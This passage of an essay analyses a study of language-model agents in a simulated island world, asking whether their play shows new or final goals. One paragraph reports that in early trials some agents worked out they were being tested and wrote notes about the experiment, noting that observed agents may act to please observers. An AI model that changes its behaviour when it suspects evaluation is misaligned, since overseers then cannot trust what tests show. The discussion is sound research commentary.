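The model's weights never changed, so any advantage had to come from the notes. To check this, the researchers deleted specific information from them. Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers of five, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. When the researchers removed every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. Another agent had been held back by a false note saying that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once the researchers deleted the note.

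Six agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher than one thrown from the ground. The researchers didn't know that their world allowed this, because a language model had written that part of the code and added the effect without being asked. The code determined what the agents could find, but no person had supplied the discovery. This clearly illustrates the difference between "determined" and "supplied" that premise 2 depends on.

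### What was new on the island

These results show that the agents learned new techniques, but they are much weaker evidence of new goals. The training data didn't include the island, but it did include basketball, bowling and building memorials. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples alone can't explain their findings. Their argument is convincing for the mid-air throw, but an agent could still have taken its ideas of what is worth doing from human text.

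Some of the activities fit the definition of a goal well. One agent celebrated a run of fifty juggling catches, then checked its records and found that the cube had never really left its hands. It cancelled the fifty-catch record and tried again under stricter rules. The agent represented a standard, compared its behaviour with it and changed what it did. The goal combined familiar ideas in a new way, and the agent set it without being told to juggle.

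Some goals also used knowledge the agent had gained on the island. One was to beat its own record for the height of a block by using the mid-air throw. Like one of DreamCoder's library routines, this technique made new goals practical but did not expand the set of goals the agent could express.

It is harder to establish whether any of these goals was final. Cloos and colleagues say that the agents appear to pursue these activities for their own sake, and nothing on the island rewarded them for spelling out a name that would vanish within the hour. But the agents had a file that described them as naturally curious, easily bored and in love with exploring, and they were instructed to embody that character, so they may have played in order to follow the instruction. The researchers ran five more agents without the file to test its influence, but the results described here come from agents that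 had it.

The agents also needed a lot of intervention to stay active. They often ended their turn and waited for a message, and in earlier trials without the hourly reset, they became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. In other early trials, before the researchers isolated them properly, some agents worked out that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. Agents that suspect they are being observed may do what they think the observers want.

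### Whether people's goals would pass

People's goals would often fail the same tests. Davidson and colleagues mention Gareth Wild, who set himself the goal of parking in every space in a particular supermarket car park. Nobody assigned him this goal, and it is hard to see what else achieving it would get him. But he already had the concepts of parking, a space and "every", so the goal was a new combination of them, like the goal of hopping round a monument without touching the ground.

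Someone who wants to restore a steam engine needs a concept that evolution could not have supplied, but usually learns it from other people, as a language model learns about bowling. A few people form concepts that nobody had before, and then have goals that nobody could have had before. If a concept counts as new only when the person could not have expressed it before, then Fodor's argument implies that nobody has ever learned a new concept. It would be unfair to apply that standard to agents but not to people.

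Whether an agent can acquire a new final goal also depends on what counts as one. A defender of the original argument might say that the restorer is only satisfying an inherited curiosity or a wish for approval, so restoring the steam engine is a means to a goal they already had. By that standard, people hardly ever acquire new final goals either. If a goal counts as final when the restorer would keep pursuing it without any further benefit, then an agent could also acquire a new final goal.

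The evidence for this is better for people than for the agents on the island. People spend their own time and money on hobbies, and persist when nobody is prompting them. The agents gave up nothing to play, since they had no other work. A stronger test would remove the agents' character descriptions and the messages telling them to continue, and make each game use up something the agent needed for another purpose. If an agent still returned to its unfinished drawings, it would be much harder to explain them as obedience.
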